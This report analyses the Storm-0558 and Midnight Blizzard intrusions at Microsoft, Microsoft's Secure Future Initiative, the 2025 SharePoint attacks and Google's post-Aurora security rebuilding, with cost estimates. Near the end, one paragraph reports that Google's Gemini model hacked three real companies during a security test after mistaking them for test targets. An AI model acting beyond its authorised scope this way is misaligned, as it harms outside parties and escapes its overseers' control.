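Few, if any, of the other victims could have detected the intrusion. Microsoft provided the log only with a premium licence, which the State Department had bought and the Commerce Department had not. When Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that it was a victim, the department could turn the log on but had no earlier records. British victims had the same problem. The US government's cybersecurity agency later reproduced the email theft and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

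The State Department also needed staff who could interpret the log. The Board heard that few organisations studied it in detail, but the department's staff had spent three years learning to recognise unusual mailbox access. Their alert revealed an intrusion that Microsoft, with around 10,000 security staff, had missed.

### How the key was stolen, and at what cost

When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had taken the key, and it had no logs that would let it find out. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including a dishonest employee and a quantum computer able to break the encryption.

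One possible route is an earlier intrusion. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a telecoms software company, and gave an Affirmed engineer access to the corporate network. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had already broken into the engineer's computer. Between April and August 2021 the group used that access to look through Microsoft's documents, apparently for information about login systems. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected, mainly because it knows of no other time the group got into its network. It has found no direct evidence of a link.

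In September 2023 Microsoft announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, and that the hackers had found it there. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. Customers therefore believed for six months that Microsoft had found and closed the gap. The Board also could not rule out that the hackers had taken other keys.

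The cost of the attack is unknown. The Board gives no estimate, and there is too little evidence to make one. The visible part of the attack looks cheap. The hackers rented ordinary servers, and Microsoft says an earlier disruption forced them to use less sophisticated infrastructure than in the past. Stealing the key may also have cost little if the group came across it during the 2021 intrusion, but it could have taken years of work or a paid insider. The group has been active since about 2000, and investigators who studied its earlier attacks on login systems judged it well resourced.

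At the prices of the Chinese contractor i-Soon, $10,000 to $75,000 an inbox, access to the 503 personal accounts alone would have sold for between $5 million and $38 million. That is a guide to what buyers might pay, and Storm-0558 may have spent far less or far more to gain the access.

### The Board's verdict

The Board was made up of government officials and private-sector experts. It could not punish Microsoft because, as CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* notes, it had no regulatory powers. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It wrote that any one of Microsoft's mistakes might have been understandable, but that together they pointed to a company that had given low priority to security investment and risk management.

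The Board's strongest evidence came from Microsoft's competitors, which handled keys and tokens more safely:

- Google, which had rebuilt its login systems after an intrusion of its own in 2009, recorded many of its tokens in a database when it issued them. A forged token would not be in the database, so Google's servers could reject it. Google also rotated keys automatically where it could.
- Amazon's cloud business gave each customer's users separate keys and had them sign each request individually. A thief who intercepted a signed request could only repeat that one action.
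- Oracle required every customer to have its own pair of keys, so no single customer's key could open everyone's data.

Most of this evidence came from the companies' own briefings to the Board, and they had reason to present themselves well. The Board recommended that the government check every year which protections the providers actually use. Still, the comparison at least shows that large cloud companies knew of these methods and considered them practical.

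In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, a group belonging to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, which had been reading the email of senior Microsoft staff. The hackers had guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step. In March Microsoft said they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Board did not investigate this intrusion, but cited it as a sign that Microsoft had not yet dealt with its weaknesses.

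### Was money the constraint?

The Board's findings suggest that Microsoft had enough money to stop Storm-0558 and failed for other reasons. As a test of this, the table lists five protections that Microsoft lacked, with the effect and cost of each. The effects are based on the Board's analysis. The costs are rough judgements based on the work involved, because nobody has published prices.

| Missing protection | Probable effect | Probable cost |
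|---|---|---|
| Alert for keys that are too old | Staff would have retired the 2016 key | Very low |
| Automatic rotation of consumer keys | The key would have stopped working before 2023 | Moderate, since Microsoft already had this for business accounts |
| Business email that rejects consumer keys | The hackers could have read only consumer mail | Low for one program, higher across all of them |
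| Database of issued tokens | Servers would have rejected the forgeries | High |
| Separate keys for each customer | One key would have opened far fewer mailboxes | High |

Any of the first three would have stopped the hackers from using this key to get into government mailboxes. Suppose all three together had needed 100 engineers for two years. At $300,000 per engineer per year, the work would have cost $60 million, or 3% of Microsoft's security spending over two years at its 2020 rate. The staffing figures are invented, but Microsoft could have afforded the work even if they were several times too low.

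Salaries were only part of the cost, however. Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys because the process had helped cause an outage, and with more than a billion customers, another one could have been very expensive. Most changes to an old system that many other programs depend on carry the same risk. Managers have to consider the cost of an outage, even though it does not appear in a security budget. Microsoft also used several code libraries to check tokens, so engineers had to find and correct the same fault in many places.

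The protections also look cheaper in hindsight than they were. Because the Board knew which key the hackers had used, it could identify the few measures that would have stopped them. Microsoft's staff had to choose among many possible weaknesses without knowing which one an attacker would try. If there were 500 such weaknesses and each cost $60 million to fix, the total would be $30 billion, one and a half times the five-year pledge.

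This argument applies less to signing keys than to most other weaknesses. A key that can open any mailbox belongs near the top of any list of risks, and Microsoft had good reason to expect an attack on it. Industry researchers link Storm-0558 to the 2009 intrusion into Google and to a 2011 theft of secret login keys from the security company RSA. Microsoft only had to rank its risks sensibly to put the signing keys first, and money was very probably not the constraint on protecting them.

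The argument that a larger budget might well have helped is stronger for Midnight Blizzard. Adding a second login step to one test account costs almost nothing, but a company of Microsoft's size may have thousands of forgotten accounts, and finding them all takes a lot of labour.

### Microsoft's reply and its incentives

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. In *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, Smith (2024) also acknowledged that stronger measures would have prevented both the Chinese and the Russian intrusions. He described the SVR as one of the best-resourced hacking agencies in the world and said its hackers had recently begun to fight for control of a system after being discovered, rather than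 withdrawing as they once did.

Microsoft evidently thought it had the wrong priorities and too few security engineers. Nadella had told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another goal, such as releasing new features or supporting old systems, and part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress with security. Microsoft also added 1,600 security engineers in the year to June 2024 and planned to add 800 more, in addition to the existing engineers it moved to its response programme, the Secure Future Initiative. At $300,000 each, the 2,400 new staff would cost about $720 million a year.

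Critics say Microsoft's priorities followed from its commercial interests. Its annual sales of security products rose from $10 billion in 2021 to more than $20 billion by 2023, according to Channel Futures' *Microsoft Security Now $20 Billion Business with 'Tremendous Momentum'*. Kalember (2021), in *The Microsoft paradox*, accused the company of adding to cyber threats and then selling protection against them. NetChoice's *Letter for the Record for US House Committee on Homeland and Security* (2024) argued that Microsoft had no incentive to improve because the government depended on it and kept buying its products. According to the letter, the Defense Department awarded Microsoft five contracts worth $45 million in the seven weeks after the company disclosed the intrusion.

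Both critics have commercial interests. Ryan Kalember was an executive at Proofpoint, a security company that competes with Microsoft, and NetChoice is a trade group whose members include Google and Amazon. The contracts are also weak evidence, because government purchases take months to arrange and officials may have agreed to these contracts before they knew of the breach.

The premium logs are better evidence than the old signing key, because Microsoft earned money from an arrangement that left customers less able to detect intruders. It charged extra for the logs that exposed the intrusion, and most of the victims had not paid for them. Microsoft earned nothing from keeping the old key in use, though it avoided the risk of another outage. The Board said that cloud companies should stop charging extra for such logs, and noted that Microsoft had recently stopped.

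## Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, about four months after discovering that Storm-0558 had been forging login tokens. The company calls the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. It has also published a headcount for the project, which large technology firms rarely do for their security work.

### From three aims to six areas

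Microsoft announced the first version of the initiative in *A new world of security* (2023), with three broad aims: defences based on artificial intelligence, better software engineering, and stronger international rules against attacks on civilians. The engineering plans included a fully automated system for managing signing keys and a promise to halve the time Microsoft took to fix flaws in its cloud. The announcement gave no budget or staff number.

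Microsoft expanded the programme in May 2024, after the Midnight Blizzard intrusion and the Cyber Safety Review Board's report. *Security above all else* (2024) divides the work into six areas and sets targets of 100% for most of them. Some targets concern "tenants", separate areas of Microsoft's cloud with their own users and settings.

- **Identities and secrets:** rotate signing keys automatically, store them in protected hardware, and give every user account a login method that resists phishing.
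- **Tenants and production systems:** remove unused and outdated systems, and stop an intruder in one tenant from moving to another.
- **Networks:** isolate Microsoft's networks from customers' and divide them into small segments.
- **Engineering systems:** restrict access to source code and to the tools that build and release software.
- **Monitoring:** store every security log for two years or more, and let customers see the relevant ones going back six months.
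- **Response:** fix serious cloud flaws faster and publish more about them.

Several of these targets match protections that Microsoft lacked in 2023. *Securing our future* (2024), Microsoft's first progress update, reports that by September 2024 the company had moved the keys that sign access tokens into protected hardware with automatic rotation. Microsoft was also moving its programs to a standard code library for checking tokens, which reduces the risk that a program accepts the wrong kind of key, as Exchange Online did. The library covered 73% of the business tokens issued for Microsoft's own applications in September 2024 and 90% in April 2025. The remaining 10% is still a concern because Storm-0558 needed only one program with this flaw.

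The May 2024 plan also called for each key to cover fewer accounts, and for "stateful" checks on every token, which probably means comparing tokens with a stored record, as Google did. In April 2025 Microsoft wrote that its new key protections help block the routes it suspects Storm-0558 used, though it had never established how the group stole the key.

### Pay, reviews and deputy security chiefs

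Microsoft tied the programme to executives' pay from July 2024. Security now determines one third of the individual part of each senior executive's annual bonus, and so less than a third of the whole bonus, according to Smith's testimony to Congress and a GeekWire report published shortly before his June 2024 hearing. Other employees discuss their security work in reviews twice a year, and it also counts towards their bonuses.

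The company also appointed deputy chief information security officers to oversee security in the engineering divisions and other important functions. By April 2025 there were 14, and all had listed and ranked the risks in their areas. Ranking risks was the step Microsoft had most clearly got wrong with its signing keys. The *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists three more posts, for suppliers, for business functions such as marketing and finance, and for compliance with European law.

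At the June 2024 hearing, a congressman cited a former employee who said he had tried to warn executives about a flaw that left customers exposed in the SolarWinds attack, a Russian espionage campaign. Smith pointed to the deputies as the remedy because their job includes picking up such warnings. It is harder to tell from outside whether they can delay a profitable product. Microsoft had just changed Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen, because of security concerns. GeekWire asked why a company that put security first had gone ahead with the feature.

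### What 34,000 engineers amounts to

The headcount first came without a period of time. Smith told Congress in June 2024 that Microsoft was dedicating the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative, and the company repeated the figure in September. In April 2025 it described the effort since launch as the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That makes it possible to calculate the amount of work:

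*34,000 engineers × 11/12 of a year ≈ 31,000 engineer-years*

The 11-month figure is odd because the programme was 17 months old in April 2025. If the total covers all 17 months, the average was about 22,000 full-time engineers. But 11 months is roughly the time between the launch and the first progress report, so Microsoft may have repeated an old total that excludes later work.

Microsoft does not publish its cost per engineer, but its 2020 figures imply about $286,000 per person, including equipment. Senior engineers in the United States cost more, but nearly half of Microsoft's employees work in other countries, where pay is usually lower. A range of $200,000 to $400,000 seems reasonable, though both ends are assumptions.

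| Cost per engineer-year | Basis | Cost of 31,000 engineer-years |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Assumed low | $6.2 billion |
| $286,000 | Microsoft's 2020 figures | $8.9 billion |
| $400,000 | Assumed high | $12.4 billion |

Even the low estimate is one and a half times the $4 billion a year that Microsoft pledged in 2021. Either Microsoft spent far more than it pledged, or it now counts some work as security that it used to put in other categories.

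The second explanation probably accounts for much of the total. Microsoft had a little over 10,000 security staff in 2023 and planned to add 2,400 engineers over two years. Even if the 34,000 included all of them, about 21,600 must have come from other work. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Revenue Rose 18% as Fiscal 2026 Workforce Fell by 5,000* (2026) puts the company's research and development staff at about 77,000 in June 2026, about 4,000 below its 2024 peak. The 21,600 would therefore be more than a quarter of the research and development staff at that peak.

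Moving that many people to security should have visibly slowed the company's other products. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects Microsoft's claim that the initiative is the largest security effort in history, because the company kept developing its main software, whereas it had halted that development for an earlier security campaign in 2002. "Equivalent" presumably means that Microsoft added up fractions of many people's time, including ordinary engineering with some security benefit. For example, an engineer who moves an old service to a newer system makes the service safer, but might have done the same work anyway.

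The total may also include contractors and training. Training would add little, since one working day for each of 228,000 employees comes to about 1,000 engineer-years. The initiative covers both Microsoft's own systems and the products it sells, and the company does not separate the two, which is a bigger problem for comparisons with state budgets. If half the work was self-defence, that half cost between $3.1 billion and $6.2 billion.

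Microsoft provided most of this by having existing staff spend less time on other work. Only about $720 million a year, for the 2,400 additional engineers, was new spending. The other work those staff would have done is a real loss, but it does not appear as a rise in spending.

Later announcements do not settle how large the programme is. *Securing our future* (2025), published that November, reports the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time on security, again without stating the period covered. If Microsoft had kept up that rate for the two years since launch, the total would be 70,000 engineer-years, worth $14 billion to $28 billion. If 35,000 is instead an update of the April total, that total grew by only 3% in seven months. *Securing our future* (2026), published that July, gives no engineer count. None of the four progress announcements gives the programme's cost. The only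 relevant sum is $17 million in awards for reporting flaws, in the November 2025 announcement.

### Beside the Cyber Mission Force

Cyber Command's Cyber Mission Force was designed for about 6,200 people, roughly 3,000 of them for offence and the teams that support it. Microsoft's figure of 34,000 is five and a half times the whole force and about 11 times the share for offence and its support. Even if three quarters of Microsoft's figure were ordinary engineering, the remaining 8,500 would outnumber the whole force.

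This does not mean Microsoft could hold off the force, because the two groups do different work. An offensive team looks for one way into a target it has chosen, while Microsoft's engineers have to close every way in that they can find, including many that no attacker would ever try. The company had removed 6.3 million inactive tenants by April 2025. If its engineers had done nothing else, 31,000 engineer-years would have allowed about nine hours for each tenant. They must have removed most of them automatically, but someone still had to check that nothing important depended on them.

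Their skills also differ. Much of Microsoft's work consists of changing settings, moving programs and keeping inventories, and few of the people who do it could break into a foreign network. But a good repair keeps working against every attacker, while a hacking tool may stop working once the vendor fixes the flaw it exploits. The American comparison also leaves out the NSA, whose hackers mostly work outside the force.

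### What the progress reports measure

The results in Microsoft's reports could show how much work the staff did, how much of the company a protection covers, or whether fewer attacks succeed. The table compares the main results across the four announcements. A dash means the announcement has no comparable figure.

| Result | Sept 2024 | April 2025 | Nov 2025 | July 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
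| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Enforced in production systems | 92% of employee accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs | Coverage |
| Tokens checked with the standard library | 73% | 90% | – | – | Coverage |
| Unused apps removed | 730,000 | – | – | 1.4 million | Effort |
| Inactive tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million | – | – | Effort |
| New alerts for signs of intrusion | – | More than 200 | More than 50 added | More than 350 in total | Effort |
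| Cloud flaws fixed within the shorter target time | – | 73% | – | – | Speed of response |

The most impressive improvement is in sign-in. A phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey stored on the user's device, works only with the real website, so an employee who falls for a fake login page has no password to give away. If the percentages for November 2025 and July 2026 measure the same thing, the share of user-device pairs without this protection fell from 0.4% to 0.03% in eight months. Assuming 223,000 employees with two devices each, that would be a drop from about 1,800 pairs to about 130.

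But a state attacker can choose which of the 130 to try, and some accounts may not be in the count. Midnight Blizzard got in through an old account in a test tenant, which might well have been left out of a percentage based on employees' accounts. Microsoft dealt with this weakness separately, and by May 2024 it had turned on a second login step by default in more than a million of its own tenants, including those for testing.

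The count of removed apps is harder to interpret. Deleting an unused app with access to company data helps because attackers could get in through it, but Microsoft does not say how many remain or how many new apps its staff create. Microsoft gave the same figure, 730,000, in May and in its September 2024 report, so this result showed no progress over the summer.

The alerts are also evidence of effort. The State Department's alert exposed Storm-0558 because staff investigated it, but outsiders cannot tell from a larger number of alerts whether Microsoft's staff would do the same.

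The share of cloud flaws fixed on time, 73%, is a closer measure of security, because attackers have more time to exploit a known flaw the longer it stays open. But this percentage can't be used to determine whether Microsoft has halved its average time to fix flaws, as it promised in 2023. The company had also widened the range of flaws it counted, which may have lowered the percentage.

Overall progress on the programme has been slow. In April 2025 Microsoft counted 28 objectives, of which five were nearing completion and 11 had made significant progress. Seven months later the numbers were five and 12. According to the *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their targets, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. If there were still 28 objectives, ten had not made significant progress more than two and a half years after the launch.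 Some delay is understandable when the target is 100%, since the last few systems are often the oldest and hardest to change.

None of these results measures whether fewer state attacks succeed. The April 2025 report mentions preventing $4 billion in attempted fraud, but criminals commit most fraud, and the sum depends on what the attempts would have earned. A useful count of state intrusions would be hard to produce. Smith told Congress that attackers had targeted resources on Microsoft's network more than 80 million times in 18 months. Two well-known intrusions are a tiny fraction of those attempts, but they exposed the email of cabinet-level officials and of Microsoft's own executives. Microsoft also cannot count intrusions it has not discovered.

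### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

Chinese state attackers were again exploiting Microsoft software in July 2025, 20 months into the programme. Their target was SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025), two groups that Microsoft links to the Chinese state, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, broke into SharePoint servers that customers ran themselves. A third group based in China, Storm-2603, used the same flaws to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

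The attackers combined a flaw that let them pose as a legitimate user with another that let them run their own code on the server (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to Microsoft's analysis, the attacks began as early as 7 July. Microsoft published its first fixes on 8 July, but the attackers soon found a way around them, and the company had to release a second round on 21 July. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Says Chinese APTs Exploited ToolShell Zero-Days Weeks Before Patch* noted that Microsoft's account left it unclear exactly which flaws the groups had used.

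Customers with an exposed server therefore had no reliable fix for about two weeks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, advised them in *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) to turn on a Microsoft scanning feature or, if they could not, to disconnect the server from the internet. By 22 July the attackers had got into dozens of organisations worldwide, according to a Bleeping Computer report quoted in Geek News Central's *Microsoft Says It Has Observed Two Named Chinese Nation-State Actors* (2025). The attacks were still going on then, so the final number was probably higher. Linen Typhoon usually spies on foreign embassies for information about governments, defence, technology and human rights groups, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SharePoint 'ToolShell' Vulnerabilities Exploited by Chinese Nation-State Hackers*.

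The attacks are only partial evidence against the Secure Future Initiative. The flaws did not affect the version of SharePoint that Microsoft runs in its own cloud, and the attackers did not need to enter Microsoft's network. Work on Microsoft's login systems, tenants or keys would not have protected a server in a customer's building. The groups exploited older software that customers have to update themselves, and many customers are slow to do so.

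The flaws, which let an outsider take over a server, count against the parts of the programme that concern products. Microsoft had promised to put security first when designing any product and to fix flaws quickly and completely. These flaws were among the most serious a product can have, and the first fix failed while attackers were already using them. A programme with tens of thousands of engineers should have been able to assign enough people to one urgent repair, so this looks more like a failure of testing or judgement than a shortage of staff.

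The attacks also show that states can sometimes reach Microsoft's customers cheaply. Once the groups had a working method, they could use it against dozens of organisations, and each additional victim probably cost very little. The cost of developing the method is unknown. The two state groups and the ransomware group more likely shared the method or copied it from one another than found it independently, but if each did find it independently, it cannot have been very hard to find.

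Microsoft's November 2025 announcement, the first after the attacks, does not mention SharePoint. The July 2026 announcement does not list intrusions either, so readers cannot use it to judge whether state attackers had less success against Microsoft's products in 2026 than in 2025. Most of its new material is about using AI to find flaws and replacing encryption that future quantum computers might break, with critical products due to switch by 2029.

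### Who checks the results

Microsoft chooses, collects and publishes all of these results itself. According to *Operationalizing security*, its staff verify the numbers before publication, and engineers must be able to trust that the reports describe their work accurately. A third party also assesses the company's progress for the board committee that sets executive bonuses, but Smith did not promise in his testimony to publish that assessment.

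Outside experts were fairly positive about the first progress report. In TechTarget's *Microsoft SFI progress report elicits cautious optimism* (2024), the security analyst Kevin Beaumont called it a good start, and Casey Ellis of the bug-reporting company Bugcrowd praised the new lines of accountability. Alex Stamos, the security chief at SentinelOne, approved of the organisational changes but said he had seen no practical or technical improvements. He wanted Microsoft to publish a detailed account of how the Russian group Midnight Blizzard had got in and what Microsoft had fixed since. He also said that Microsoft had been quietly telling customers throughout 2024 that the Russians had stolen their information.

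SentinelOne competes with Microsoft, so Stamos had a commercial reason to be critical. But his request was reasonable, because a detailed account of one failure, like the Board's review of Storm-0558, would let outsiders check whether the programme had fixed the causes of that failure.

The published numbers are probably accurate, though limited. Some are unflattering, such as the 73% of cloud flaws fixed on time, and a company that wanted to mislead would have left them out. Internal checks can catch a wrong number, but they do not prevent Microsoft from dropping a measure when progress slows or from changing what a percentage covers. The token figure was 90% in April 2025 and does not appear in the two later announcements. Executives whose bonuses depend partly on such measures also have a reason to prefer targets they can reach. Microsoft could answer much of the criticism with little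 effort by publishing the same measures every time, the totals behind each percentage, and a summary of the third party's assessment.

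## Google's security spending since the 2009 intrusion

Google began rebuilding its security in 2010 in response to an intrusion by Chinese hackers whom industry researchers link to Storm-0558. This was about 13 years before Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative. The cost of the work is hard to estimate from Google's published spending figures, but the company's engineers have described in some detail how long it took and why.

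### Operation Aurora

Google detected Operation Aurora, an attack from China on its corporate network, in mid-December 2009. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that the attackers had stolen unspecified intellectual property and had targeted at least 20 other large companies. Google believed that one of their main aims was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers apparently got into only two Gmail accounts, where they saw subject lines and details such as the date the account was opened, but not the text of any emails.

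Most public information about how the attackers got in comes from an unnamed person with knowledge of Google's investigation, quoted in a New York Times report that the Deccan Herald also carried. The attackers sent an instant message to a Google employee in China, who clicked on a link to a website that infected the employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then the developers' source code repository. They copied the code of Gaia, the system that logs users in to almost all of Google's services. The raid took less than two days, but the attackers seemed to know in advance who worked on Gaia, so they had probably spent much longer preparing.

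A second loss became public only in 2013, when current and former US officials said that the attackers had reached a database of court orders for surveillance (The Japan Times, 2013). China could have learned from the orders which of its agents the United States was watching through their Gmail accounts. Google did not mention the database in its 2010 announcement, perhaps because such orders are usually secret.

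### What Google rebuilt

Before Aurora, Google focused on keeping intruders out of its internal network, and anyone who got in had wide access. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, described this kind of security as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". The wide access helps explain how the intruders could reach source code in California after one click in China.

The replacement, BeyondCorp, does not trust a computer just because it is on the company's network. The paper *BeyondCorp*, by Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, explains that access depends on the user, the device and the device's condition. When an employee opens an internal application, the request first goes to a proxy server, which checks a certificate that identifies the computer, confirms who the user is, and decides whether that person may use that application on that machine. A stolen password is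 not enough to get in, and a hijacked computer can reach only what its owner is allowed to reach. BeyondCorp would have made Aurora harder but not impossible, because the attackers eventually took over the computers of developers who needed the source code for their work.

From early 2017, Google also required all employees to log in with a security key, a small USB device that makes logins resistant to phishing. The basic model retailed for $20, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018). At that price, two keys for each of Google's 85,000 employees would have cost about $3.4 million, not counting the staff time to hand them out and replace lost ones. The NSA's 2013 budget for buying software flaws was more than seven times that amount.

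In 2017 Google described Titan, a security chip it designed to check a server's startup software before the server runs it. Without this check, an attacker who had tampered with that software could keep access to the server even after all its other software was reinstalled. Google later put a version of the chip in its Pixel phones.

Two Google teams study attackers and their methods. The Threat Analysis Group tracks state hackers, criminals and companies that sell spyware, and Google warns users when foreign governments target them. Project Zero, announced in 2014, looks for zero-days in widely used software, including other companies' products. It normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Each fix can make a state's stockpiled zero-day useless, so Project Zero can raise a state's costs without Google matching that state's budget.

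### What the published figures cover

In August 2021 Google made its largest public commitment, pledging $10 billion over five years, or $2 billion a year, to "strengthen cybersecurity". It made the pledge at the same White House meeting where Microsoft promised $20 billion. The money was to expand zero-trust programmes (security on the BeyondCorp model), protect the software supply chain and improve the security of open-source software. Google also promised to give $100 million to outside foundations that look after open-source software and to train 100,000 Americans in fields such as IT support.

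Much of the $10 billion pledge was evidently for other people's security. Two months after the pledge, Google Cloud's *Google Announces Cybersecurity Action Team* (2021) cited the $10 billion while introducing a team to advise business and government customers. Another Google Cloud page presented the pledge as a way to improve the security of governments and, by extension, of companies. Google gave no breakdown when it announced the pledge, so the share for its own defence could be from a small fraction to more than half. A quarter would be $500 million a year, half the lowest estimate of China's offensive budget.

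Google's five-year pledge ended in August 2026. As with Microsoft's pledge, outsiders cannot tell from the accounts whether Google kept it. The answer also depends on which spending counts. Google bought Mandiant, a company that investigates intrusions, for $5.4 billion in 2022. If Google counted that purchase, the deal covered more than half the pledge.

The table classifies the main published figures. None of them separates out the protection of Google DeepMind's model weights.

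| Figure | Amount | Type of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge of August 2021 | $10 billion over five years | Mixed, with no breakdown |
| Support for open-source foundations | $100 million | Product security, mostly for software Google does not own |
| Security and privacy staff, mid-2010s | More than 500 people | Self-defence and product security |
| Bug bounties, 2022 to 2024 | $10–12 million a year | Mainly product security |
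| Purchase of Mandiant, 2022 | $5.4 billion | Security business |
| Purchase of Wiz, agreed in 2025 | $32 billion | Security business |

The $32 billion price of Wiz is the largest figure but the least relevant to Google's own defence, because it is the price of a business that sells software for finding weaknesses in customers' cloud systems. Google may use some of Wiz's technology itself, as it uses Mandiant's investigators to help track state hackers, but the purchase price does not measure that benefit.

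Bug bounties cost Google about 0.6% of what it pledged to spend on security each year. The cost is low partly because Google pays outside researchers only for the flaws they find, whereas it pays its own engineers whether they find any or not.

The old headcount is probably the best guide to what Google spent on security while it was rebuilding. At $300,000 each, 500 people would have cost $150 million a year. The NSA's GENIE programme alone had a budget more than four times that size in 2013. The headcount includes privacy staff, but it probably leaves out many of the network and software engineers who built BeyondCorp, so the rebuilding could have cost several times more.

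The $10 billion cannot explain the main changes, because Google had made security keys compulsory and moved more than half its computers to the new network by 2017, four years before it pledged the money.

### Did the rebuilding work?

Google's clearest result is against fake login pages. It told KrebsOnSecurity in July 2018 that there had been no reported or confirmed takeovers of employees' work accounts in the about 18 months since it made security keys compulsory. That is impressive for a company with more than 85,000 employees, but the claim covers only one way of breaking in, and only takeovers that Google had noticed.

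Besides the token database and automatic key rotation, the Cyber Safety Review Board credited Google with shortening the life of tokens it does not record, adopting hardware keys and overhauling its internal network. However, the Board noted that the database check does not work for other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's login system. The Board based its account of Google's practice on Google's own briefing.

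Google's public record since 2009 is not clean either:

- In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and Britain's GCHQ were copying data from the private cables between Google's data centres. Google sped up its plans to encrypt those links.
- In June 2025 criminals took business customers' contact details from a Google database held in Salesforce, another company's sales software. The group was known for telephoning employees and posing as technical support.
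- In September 2025 Google said that someone had created a fraudulent account in the system police use to request users' data. According to Google, the account made no requests and obtained no data.
- In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI technology. He had copied the files to a personal account.

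BeyondCorp controls which employees can use which internal applications, and it was not designed to stop any of these cases. Ding was an authorised user, so checking his identity could not reveal what he meant to do with the files. The NSA and GCHQ avoided BeyondCorp by tapping cables that Google had left unencrypted, and the public learned of it only through a leak. This 2013 case is the most important for comparing budgets, because the attackers were two of the best-funded agencies in the world.

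No repeat of Aurora, in which a foreign state's hackers got deep into Google's network and took its source code, is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because Google may have missed an intrusion or chosen not to disclose it. Suppose a company detects half of all state intrusions and publicly discloses a third of those it detects. Each intrusion then has a one-in-six chance of becoming public, and a company that had suffered three would have a 58% chance (5/6 × 5/6 × 5/6) that none became public. These rates are invented, but Aurora suggests that they are not too pessimistic. Most of the other victims never acknowledged the attack, and Walker said they either had not discovered it or had not wanted to disclose it.

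Google was unusually open in 2010, but it does not publish every security incident. It confirmed on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini AI model had got into the systems of three outside companies during a test in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). The model had mistaken them for part of the test. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had learned of this at the end of July and made sure the three companies knew, but felt it did not need to tell the public. Nobody had broken into Google, so the case is not evidence about its defences, but it does show how much discretion a company has over what outsiders learn.

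The rebuilding very probably made Google harder to enter, because it removed the weakness that Aurora had exploited and added a check that would have caught Storm-0558's forgeries. Outsiders cannot tell how much harder. Even if there were truly no intrusions afterward, that would not prove the rebuilding prevented them, because state hackers choose among targets, and those who wanted American officials' email in 2023 could get it from Microsoft.

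### Why the work took so long

Google started BeyondCorp in 2010, according to *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017). *Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) explains why Google could not move quickly. Engineers had to install a certificate on every computer and change the equipment at every network connection. That took years, and it took several more before the network could assign access based on an inventory of devices. Any program that needed to connect directly to a server would stop working on the new network, and nobody had a complete list of such programs.

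To find programs that would not work on the new network, the team built a simulator that ran on employees' computers. It recorded each connection that the new network would block, but let it through. If a computer produced no such records over time, the team could move it safely. Otherwise, someone had to change or replace the program that made the connection. Once most browser-based applications were behind the proxy, the team used this process to move over half of Google's computers within a year.

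Google also had advantages that most companies lack. It already preferred browser-based applications, which were the easiest to move. Staff no longer needed to connect through a virtual private network (VPN) to work remotely, and Peck and colleagues roughly estimated that the resulting gain in productivity easily outweighed the cost of the project. If so, one of Google's most important security measures had a negative net cost, and no spending total would reflect its value.

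More money could probably have shortened the last stage. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, 2023) reports that management support faded after the early success and that work on difficult programs was underfunded. Employees could grant themselves exceptions for programs known to be incompatible, and the number of people on the old network grew. Progress resumed when Google formed a dedicated team, set deadlines and made particular groups responsible for the remaining programs. Senior managers' attention mattered as much as the budget, because the programs belonged to many departments and no single executive could order all of them to change.

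The early stages would have been much harder to speed up. Engineers could not repair a program until they knew it would fail, and they learned that by watching people work over months. Moving everyone at once would have halted much of the company. Hiring twice as many engineers might have sped up the repairs, but it would not have cut the months of observation in half.

By June 2023, 13 years after starting the work, Google had moved its employees off the old privileged network, but some programs still depended on a VPN. At the same pace, Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative would reach a similar point in about 2036. Microsoft may well be faster because it can copy methods that Google had to invent, but it has more old software and many more customers who depend on that software.

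## Apple's attempt to make attacks on phones more expensive

Apple does not appear to have published its security budget or the size of its security staff. At a White House meeting in August 2021, Microsoft pledged $20 billion and Google $10 billion, while Apple promised a programme without naming a sum. The White House said Apple would work with its suppliers, including more than 9,000 in the United States, to spread measures such as multi-factor login, security training and event logging. Because the programme concerned Apple's supply chain, it gives little indication of what the company spends on securing its phones.

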